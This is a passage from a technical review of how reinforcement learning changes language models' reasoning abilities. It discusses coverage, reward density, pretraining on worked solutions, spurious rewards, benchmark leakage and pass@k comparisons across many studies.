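The researchers then gave the one-in-232 models four or eight times as many attempts, and 15 of these 20 runs learned the switch. The fitted curve gives 15.1, but it was fitted to all the runs that started from a base model, including these, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the standard budget to have a 50% chance of learning it, which the researchers did not try.

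The count also leaves out the model's improvement during training. In one comparison, the number of groups stayed fixed while the number of different problems varied. The switch was learned in 6 of 10 runs when each problem was shown once, and in all 10 when each was shown 64 times. The count predicted about 6 in both cases because it uses the base model's success rate, but the success rate rises as the model practises the same problems. Dividing a fixed budget into eight fresh starts from the base model reduced the number of successful cases from 9 of 10 to 3 of 10, because each restart discarded the model's progress.

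The figure of 35 should not be applied to other models. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the training settings, runs with a lower learning rate (smaller weight changes at each step) needed two to three times as many successful groups, and runs with a strong KL penalty needed about one and a half times as many. Their largest model had 85 million weights. They could not run the experiment on a seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 model because it did not play whole games reliably enough. Their more general finding is that in all 13 settings they tried, the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of successful attempts or the number of different problems solved.

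### Film quotations and one AIME problem

Clay and colleagues worked with much larger models and a simpler task, the exact film quotation. They sampled each model 10,000 times before and after training. The models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
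| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The final success rates tracked the starting rates rather than model size. The largest model was the only one that never produced the quotation, and it learned nothing. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 training steps and then improved rapidly. At its starting rate, about 25% of groups of eight would contain at least one success, compared with 4% for Qwen3-1.7B and 2% for Qwen2-1.5B.

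These four models differ in more than their starting rates, so a comparison within one model is more informative. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2-1.5B on the quotation before reinforcement learning, when its success rate was 7.96%. Training with the sparse reward then raised the rate to 92.5%. With the same reward, the unmodified model went from 0.31% to 0.71%, and a third copy, trained to avoid the quotation, stayed at 0%.

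The results also show that a model can learn despite low coverage. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose about twentyfold under the sparse reward, although the paper describes the model as having "failed entirely". More training might have raised the rate further, as it did for the rare switch in the puzzle world.

The AIME problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, for a total of 118. This counts (0, 0) twice, so the answer is 117.

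The dense reward gave partial credit for five intermediate results, worth 0.05 to 0.25 each and capped at 0.6 in total. The correct answer earned 1, and the near-miss answer, 118, earned 0.6. The base model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2% with this reward, but only to 10.2% with the sparse reward. A copy of the model fine-tuned on the answer started at 26.6% and reached about 86% with either reward. On this problem, partial credit made a large difference only when full success was rare at the start.

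Clay and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support in the base model". They present this as a correction to the view that reinforcement learning only selects among existing behaviours. Their experiments do not establish the claim, because every model that improved under the dense reward had already succeeded occasionally before training, and the models with no observed successes before training still had none afterwards.

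They add that the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one worked example they had used for fine-tuning. These may be new combinations of steps, but the base model might already produce such solutions occasionally.

The AIME model trained to avoid the correct answer shows where partial credit can stop working. Under the dense reward, its average score rose to about 0.6. An attempt earns 0.6 for getting all five intermediate results but the wrong final answer, or for answering 118. The model had probably recovered most of the solution, but it had to produce 117 to score higher, so the dense reward had become sparse again.

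This case is artificial because the researchers had trained the model against the right answer, and it may still have been able to do all of the mathematics except give the final number. Qwen3-8B is a fairer test because nobody had trained it against the quotation. It produced the quotation in none of 10,000 samples, so its true success rate was probably below 0.03%, and the edit-distance reward did not help. But this result comes from one model and one arbitrary sentence, and a reward whose partial credit led more reliably toward the goal might have worked better.

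### A wall or a price in attempts

With a sparse reward, the coverage condition is better described as a need for enough attempts than as an absolute limit on what the model can learn. Softmax gives every token some probability, so no response is strictly impossible under ordinary sampling, and a model with a success rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. In the puzzle experiment, no run learned a particular switch with the standard budget, but it became learnable with four to eight times as many attempts.

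If the base model succeeds rarely enough, training needs an impractical number of rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million. If 35 successes in separate groups were enough to teach a skill, as in the puzzle world, that many rollouts could teach a skill that the base model gets right about once in 150,000 attempts. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 10% of the time completes the whole calculation about once in ten billion attempts. Reaching 35 successes would then take about 350 billion rollouts, or some 66,000 training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The threshold for a large language model may be very different, but even a threshold ten times lower would require about 6,600 such runs.

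The number of attempts needed for a success can also change during training. It falls when the model improves on problems that use the same skill, and it rises when a more familiar action keeps earning rewards, as the key did. When successes are very rare, training might therefore lower the success rate faster than extra attempts can make up for it. The puzzle experiment did not show whether this happens, because the researchers gave extra attempts only to the least rare of the three switches that no run had learned.

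## Why can base models already solve some mathematics problems?

The number of attempts reinforcement learning needs depends on the base model's starting success rate. In mathematics, that rate is often high enough for training to work, largely because pretraining text contains millions of problems with solutions worked out line by line. A model that learns to predict such text can also write it, and some of the solutions it writes are correct.

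### How next-token prediction teaches whole solutions

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, reproduce a typical worked solution. A bag contains 8 red marbles and an unknown number b of blue ones. Drawing a red marble wins 3 dollars, drawing a blue one loses 3 dollars, and the average winnings are 1 dollar. The solution writes the chances of red and blue as 8/(8 + b) and b/(8 + b), and sets up the equation

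3 × 8/(8 + b) − 3 × b/(8 + b) = 1.

Multiplying by 8 + b gives 24 − 3b = 8 + b, so b = 4.

The probability of writing this entire solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small improvements in next-token prediction can raise it greatly. If a solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, it writes that exact solution about once in 38,000 attempts. At 95% per token, the rate is about once in 170 attempts, and at 99% it is more than once in three. The model's success rate is higher than its rate of writing any one exact solution, because the checker accepts any derivation that ends in 4.

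The intermediate lines of a worked solution also make each prediction easier. If the text gave only the question and the answer, the model would have to predict the answer directly from the question. When the steps are written out, each line needs one small operation, such as clearing a denominator. The same operations appear in many other problems, so the model can reuse them on a problem it has never seen.

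Mathematical text contains unusually many of the successful responses that the coverage theorems depend on, and developers can have a model write more. TinyGSM, one such collection, has 12.3 million grade-school problems with solutions in Python, and OpenMathInstruct2, the source of the marble problem, has 14 million problems with solutions in prose and algebra. Mathematical notation is mostly the same everywhere, so a model can learn the same manipulations from a physics textbook and a school worksheet. Difficulty rises in small steps from primary-school exercises to contests, and harder problems reuse the methods of easier ones.

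Many answers are also a single number, so a program can discard wrong solutions from generated data and reward right ones in reinforcement learning, although this doesn't help the model find a solution. A model has much less to imitate in fields where people rarely write down how they reached a decision.

### Which worked solutions reinforcement learning amplifies

This account is hard to test on commercial models because their developers rarely publish the training data. Zhao and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on known mixtures of mathematical text. They added three collections of worked solutions. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions contain no code, so the researchers could usually tell which collection a model's response resembled. They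 then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

In nearly every mixture, the model switched to a single format within the first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. One small model initially wrote 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up writing almost only TinyGSM code.

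The advantage calculation favours the format with the highest success rate, because its rollouts score above the group average more often. Most runs settled on that format, but some did not. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the small model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, although its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start, and it finished with a lower score. The larger model often settled on ordinary prose, even in one mixture where prose was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM code. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more capacity to solve problems in words.

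These results show that reinforcement learning selected among formats from pretraining, but the experiment could not easily have detected a new one. Zhao and colleagues counted every response without recognizable code as prose, which would include any unfamiliar style of written solution.

More worked solutions in pretraining also made reinforcement learning more effective. Of the small models pretrained on text containing one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM, the one with eight copies gained the most from PPO and reached about 60% on GSM8K.

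The choice of worked solutions had a much larger effect on harder problems. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone.

| Worked solutions in pretraining | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three collections | 33.4% | 43.8% |

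Adding OpenMathInstruct2 raised the starting score by nearly 29 percentage points, far more than reinforcement learning added to any model. Part of OpenMathInstruct2 derives from the MATH training set, so it resembles the test. The same is true of OpenMathInstruct1, but that dataset is smaller, was generated by a weaker model, and has solutions that use code. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

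The gains after reinforcement learning on easier problems fit the idea that problems at neighbouring levels of difficulty require some of the same skills. Zhao and colleagues used another language model to classify the errors that training had corrected, and most were misreadings of the question or flawed algebra and logic, rather than slips in arithmetic. The transfer was limited, though, as accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

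### Checking and backtracking

Published solutions usually omit the author's false starts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, and found few signs of writers checking a result or abandoning an approach.

These habits can determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same PPO training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

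Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its work, backtracked, set intermediate goals and reasoned backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference in the models' results after training, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen. When they instead fine-tuned Llama on blank reasoning, or on filler text as long as the real solutions, it reached only about 30–35% accuracy, so longer responses alone did not help.

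Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same habits. A failed attempt at Countdown can still contain correct arithmetic and a sensible way of searching, and reinforcement learning can later select the searches that succeed. During training, the model used checking and backtracking more, and intermediate goals and backward reasoning less.

The habits can also come from more general text. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web documents that showed them, had a language model rewrite these as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. With only 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen. The same amount of similarly rewritten text without the habits had little effect.

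The experiment covers only one puzzle and two small models, but its controls are strong evidence that the habits mattered. It also shows that a model's starting success rate does not fully predict what it can learn. Qwen and Llama solved similar numbers of puzzles at first, but Qwen already searched in a way that reinforcement learning could make more frequent.

### How much exposure is enough

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured how much pretraining text about a particular kind of problem a model needs. They generated arithmetic problems and set the same calculations in different contexts, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. In a simple zoo problem, there might be 2 elephants and 4 more lions than elephants, and the model would have to find the total number of animals. They varied the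 difficulty by changing the number of operations.

In one experiment, models with 100 million weights were pretrained on 10 billion tokens. The text included problems of 2 to 20 operations in a familiar context, but only two-operation problems in a rare one. The share of rare-context problems varied between models. The models were then trained with GRPO on 200,000 samples, half from each context, with up to 20 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

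Reinforcement learning failed to produce success in the rare context when the models had no exposure to it or only 0.1%. With 1% exposure, the models learned to solve rare-context problems, including some with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 60% in pass@128. The pretraining text contained no long problems in the rare context, so the models had to combine its vocabulary with longer calculations from the familiar context. Their correct solutions mostly had the same structure as familiar-context solutions on easier problems, but differed more often on harder ones.

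The 1% figure is not a general threshold. If the researchers measured the share in tokens, 1% was about 100 million tokens of very simple, uniform problems. They also used a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, and more attempts might have lowered the threshold, as they did in the puzzle world. The result is stronger evidence that a little basic material can be enough than that 0.1% is always too little.

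In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems of 2 to 10 operations and varied the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems. The results followed the pattern the coverage condition predicts. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved, did not produce these gains.

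Mid-training on worked solutions can enable a base model to solve more problems. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Giving reinforcement learning 20% of the budget produced the best pass@1 at that difficulty, while giving it 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. On those harder problems, combining the two methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

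The researchers also tested three rewards that counted intermediate steps as well as the final answer. After training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations was 5.6% with the answer-only reward and between 9.0% and 9.9% with the other three.

### How early in pretraining reinforcement learning works

If worked solutions supply the initial successes, reinforcement learning should start to work once the model has trained on enough of them. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They saved copies of a one-billion-parameter model as it trained on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them from high-quality mathematical text, and applied GRPO directly to these copies.

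After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. A 2% success rate is low but usable, because if it applied to every problem, about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The 18% is a favourable figure, because some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues left those runs out of the reported scores. The 2% also comes from a different test format, in which the model, before reinforcement learning, saw eight solved examples first.

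By 10 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it used no worked solutions to the training problems. Fine-tuning in this comparison used one solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem on average, fine-tuning alone gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning. The varied solutions exposed the model to methods it did not find by sampling its own solutions.

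Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while direct reinforcement learning raised both. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes the narrowing that others attribute to reinforcement learning.

The data support a more modest interpretation, that reinforcement learning had less room to raise pass@32 because fine-tuning had already raised it considerably. By 10 billion tokens, both routes had reached similar levels. A rise in pass@32 also does not show that the model solved problems it could never solve before. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 81%.

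Fine-tuning did clearer harm outside mathematics, where it lowered average scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points. Direct reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged. Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging the weight updates from the two methods at every step. This preserved the general scores and gave the highest pass@32 among the methods that used one solution per problem, but it lowered pass@1.

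On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried a model four times as large, which started with a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. They also pretrained the original model on another 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning, which produced a much larger gain, enough for direct reinforcement learning to match ordinary fine-tuning. This is some of the best evidence for the worked-example account, because the relevant text helped where extra size did not. However, the models were small, and their original training mixture already had far more mathematics than ordinary web text.

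### Why random rewards helped Qwen

According to Clay and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that Qwen models improved on mathematics benchmarks when trained with rewards that were random or favoured wrong answers. Other model families did not consistently improve. Qwen2.5-Math, which already reasoned in code some of the time, did so more often after this training.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards. The first gives every response a 50% chance of earning 1. The second gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third gives 1 to responses that match a wrong answer chosen by majority vote among the model's attempts.

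A purely random reward should not favour any response on average. Each response is as likely to score above the group average as below it, so its expected advantage is zero. Any consistent effect must come from another part of the training procedure.

Clipping is one possible explanation. GRPO usually stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. A token that starts at 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round of updates. A token that starts at 90% would reach the limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Even random rewards could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different responses.

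Clay and colleagues give a related explanation. Random rewards on a narrow set of prompts can make the model more certain of its most common responses. That helps if those responses are usually right, as they are for Qwen2.5-Math on many mathematics problems. If the set is broad, random rewards reinforce all kinds of arbitrary behaviour, and the model gradually loses what it learned.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 prompts from general chatbot conversations. With the mathematics prompts, the model's scores rose on two benchmarks, MATH and AMC. With the conversation prompts, its MATH score barely improved, its AMC score fell, and its entropy jumped at the first training step.

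By contrast, a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model trained on 100 mathematics prompts became slightly more certain, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. When Clay and colleagues used 10,000 mixed prompts instead, all three scores collapsed after about 400 steps.

The experiment shows that the choice of prompts matters, but it doesn't show which property of the prompts is responsible. The narrow and broad sets differ in subject as well as size, and the model sees each prompt in the smaller set far more often. A better comparison would include 10,000 mathematics prompts and 100 general ones.

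The explanation also fits Olmo poorly. Olmo already solved 86% of GSM8K problems, so making its usual responses more likely should have kept its score high. Random updates must have damaged its mathematical ability in some other way.

### Whether benchmark problems had leaked

A simpler explanation for Qwen's gains may be that its pretraining text contained the benchmark problems. If the model had memorized their answers, any training that made it recall them more often would raise its score, even with a random reward. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this area to such contamination.

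*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this recall inside the model and identifies layers that, it argues, switch the model from reasoning to memorized answers after training with spurious rewards. But it treats a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better reasoning or luck would produce the same pattern, so the evidence partly assumes the memorization it is meant to show.

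The evidence against leakage is also indirect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, because none of its datasets appear among the sources listed for that model. The list cannot rule out overlap, since a web page can reproduce a problem without naming its source dataset. Zhao and colleagues also note that the synthetic mathematics and code used to pretrain Qwen models remain undisclosed. Stronger tests would be to see whether the model can complete a benchmark problem word for word from its opening, or to repeat the random-reward experiment on newly written problems.

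Worked solutions in the training data and leaked benchmark problems can both contribute to a base model's success. A leaked problem with its solution is also a worked example, but it may raise the success rate on that problem without helping much on others. The benchmark score would then overstate how often the model can solve new problems.

Leakage is a much weaker objection to the controlled experiments. Llama caught up with Qwen on Countdown even after fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers, so its improvement cannot have depended on memorizing correct answers. Zhang and colleagues generated all their problems themselves and used separate data for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Their models still needed some exposure to a context before reinforcement learning could improve their performance in it.

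## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning makes models more accurate on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about where the gain comes from. According to the amplification view, training only increases how often the model gives successful responses that the base model already produces. The arguments for this view use a formula for the ideal result of training and comparisons of pass@k before and after training. Both support a weaker conclusion than people often draw from them.

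### What ideal training would do to a success rate

Many reinforcement learning algorithms maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write m(z) for the base model's probability of response z, t(z) for the trained model's, r(z) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The objective is

(average of r(z) over the trained model's responses) − β × KL(t, m),

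where KL(t, m) is the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model. The best possible trained model is

t*(z) = m(z) × exp(r(z)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of m(z) × exp(r(z)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Rearranging the formula gives r(z) = β log(t*(z)/m(z)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(t, t*). The first term is the same for every trained model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when t = t*.

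With a 0/1 reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) and then rescales everything. A success rate of p becomes

p* = p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)).

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000:

| Base model's success rate | Ideal success rate after training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 68.8% |
| One in a million | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 0.002% |
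| Exactly zero | Exactly zero |

The last row is central to the amplification argument because ideal training assigns zero probability to any response that the base model cannot produce. Ideal training also keeps the correct solutions in their original proportions. If the base model reaches the right answer by factoring ten times as often as by the quadratic formula, the trained model does too.

A neural network's success rate is never exactly zero, so the last row of the table doesn't apply to it. Softmax gives every token some probability. How far training can raise a tiny success rate depends on β, the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the ideal model would solve every problem whose initial success rate is above zero. A developer can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference copy with the trained model. A second round at β = 0.1 would then raise the 2.2% in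 the table to 99.8%.

The formula describes the best possible result, regardless of how many rollouts training would need to find it. It also treats each problem independently, so it doesn't account for how training on one problem affects the success rate on others, or whether such training can teach the model to combine skills it had only used separately.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the 0/1 version of the formula and proves, as a consequence, that ideal training cannot lower pass@k for any k, because it never lowers a success rate. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts, the cause must be something the formula leaves out.

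### Pass@k curves that cross

If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve even with many attempts. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing pass@k before and after training, for k up to 1,024. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Other developers had trained most of these models with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. Yue and colleagues also tested two programming models and one model that solves mathematics problems with images.

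In all three domains, the trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind.

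Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed both measures during the run:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

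By step 450, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems within 256 attempts than it had at the start. The drop was small early in training. On the easier MATH-500, six algorithms all left pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. Whether base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark, as the paper states, therefore depends on how many attempts they get and how long training lasts.

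Average scores don't show which problems a model gained or lost in training, so Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed four problems that the base model had solved, and solved one that the base model had not.

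Less varied output explains part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model sample more randomly to match the base model's entropy, it solved somewhat more problems but still fewer than the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. Most groups of attempts on such a problem contain no success to reinforce, while updates from other problems keep changing the weights, as happened with the rare switches in the puzzle world.

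Bansal and colleagues attribute this kind of narrowing to supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in this comparison went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for the curves to cross.

### Whether the base model would have written the same solutions

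A trained model might solve the same problems as its base model but by new methods. To check this, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty −log q per token. A low perplexity means the model predicts the text well. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model.

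Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is a poor test for novelty because it averages over the whole response. Suppose the base model gives each token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 90%. The perplexity is then 1.11. If one decisive token instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, although the base model would almost never generate that token. The test shows that the trained model writes in a style the base model is likely to produce, but it could easily miss a new idea.

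Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had a much higher pass@k than that base model at every k they tested. This fits the coverage condition, since a teacher can supply solutions that the student would hardly ever sample. However, DeepSeek-R1 itself came from reinforcement learning on a much larger model, and the distilled and reinforced models learned from different data.

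Wu and colleagues removed the second difference by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset separately with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning matched or improved on the base model's score on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four and raised it on two. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, DAPO scored 55.2%, the base model 63.2% and supervised fine-tuning 66.9%.

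### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A response can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so a base model's high pass@k may partly reflect lenient scoring. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. It counts a response only if the answer is right and another language model judges that the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer, is correct.

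The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

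Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can favour correct reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's responses reason correctly, that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The average advantage is then 0.9 − 0.26 = +0.64 for responses with correct reasoning and 0.1 − 0.26 = −0.16 for those with faulty reasoning, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more common.

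This argument is compatible with amplification, because sound reasoning must already occur before GRPO can reinforce it. The argument fails when a faulty method reaches the right answer more often than a sound one, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In their training run, many responses to the easier problems still contained flawed reasoning after nearly all the answers were right.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on the link between answers and reasoning. Reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5 models more accurate, but it did not reliably increase the effect of the written reasoning on the final answer or a verifier's ability to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

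CoT-Pass@K is also only as reliable as the judge that checks the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 solutions with correct answers and damaged the reasoning in different ways. One edit changed a number in the middle of the solution, and another deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and restored the final answer. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of those with the changed number. Deleting the last quarter also made little difference to the acceptance rate, and two larger judges were no better at detecting either edit.

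The audit weakens the AIME result but does not overturn it. Taşaltı and colleagues found that CoT-Pass@K was on average 19.7 points below pass@k for Qwen2.5 models, compared with 4.1 points for newer models, so judges do reject many of the older models' solutions. The judges may recognize incoherent or mostly missing reasoning but overlook a single wrong number. A trained model could then score higher partly because its solutions look more complete.

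Yue and colleagues read solutions themselves instead of using a model judge. For GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they read every response with a correct answer. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These checks are more trustworthy than an unreliable judge, but the AIME samples are tiny and come from a 7-billion-parameter model, so they cannot settle what happened with the 32-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues tested.

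### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can guess some answers without reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would guess the correct answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a high pass@1,024 on AIME is weak evidence of mathematical ability unless someone reads the solutions.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. A hundred random guesses from these 30 answers would include the right one about 97% of the time. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in the set when given 8,192 attempts at each.

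Yue and colleagues tried to remove guessable problems from AIME 2024. They asked the model for answers without any reasoning and discarded every problem it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The curves for the 18 remaining problems looked much the same. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which is stronger evidence against guessing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

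Dragoi and colleagues propose supplementing pass@k with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, GRPO raised the share solved at least 20% of the time from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%.

With a 20% success threshold, reinforcement learning expands what the model can do. But both sides already agree that it makes success more reliable, and this threshold excludes the rare successes they disagree about. A better test would use a much lower threshold and a check that rules out guessing. A lucky guess isn't evidence of coverage, and it can harm training because it earns the same reward as a real solution and reinforces any faulty reasoning that came before it.

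### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with more attempts, usually 4,096 or 8,192 per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 on other benchmarks. They sorted the problems by whether only the base model, only the trained model, both or neither had solved them at least once. The table gives the totals across mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions.

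| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

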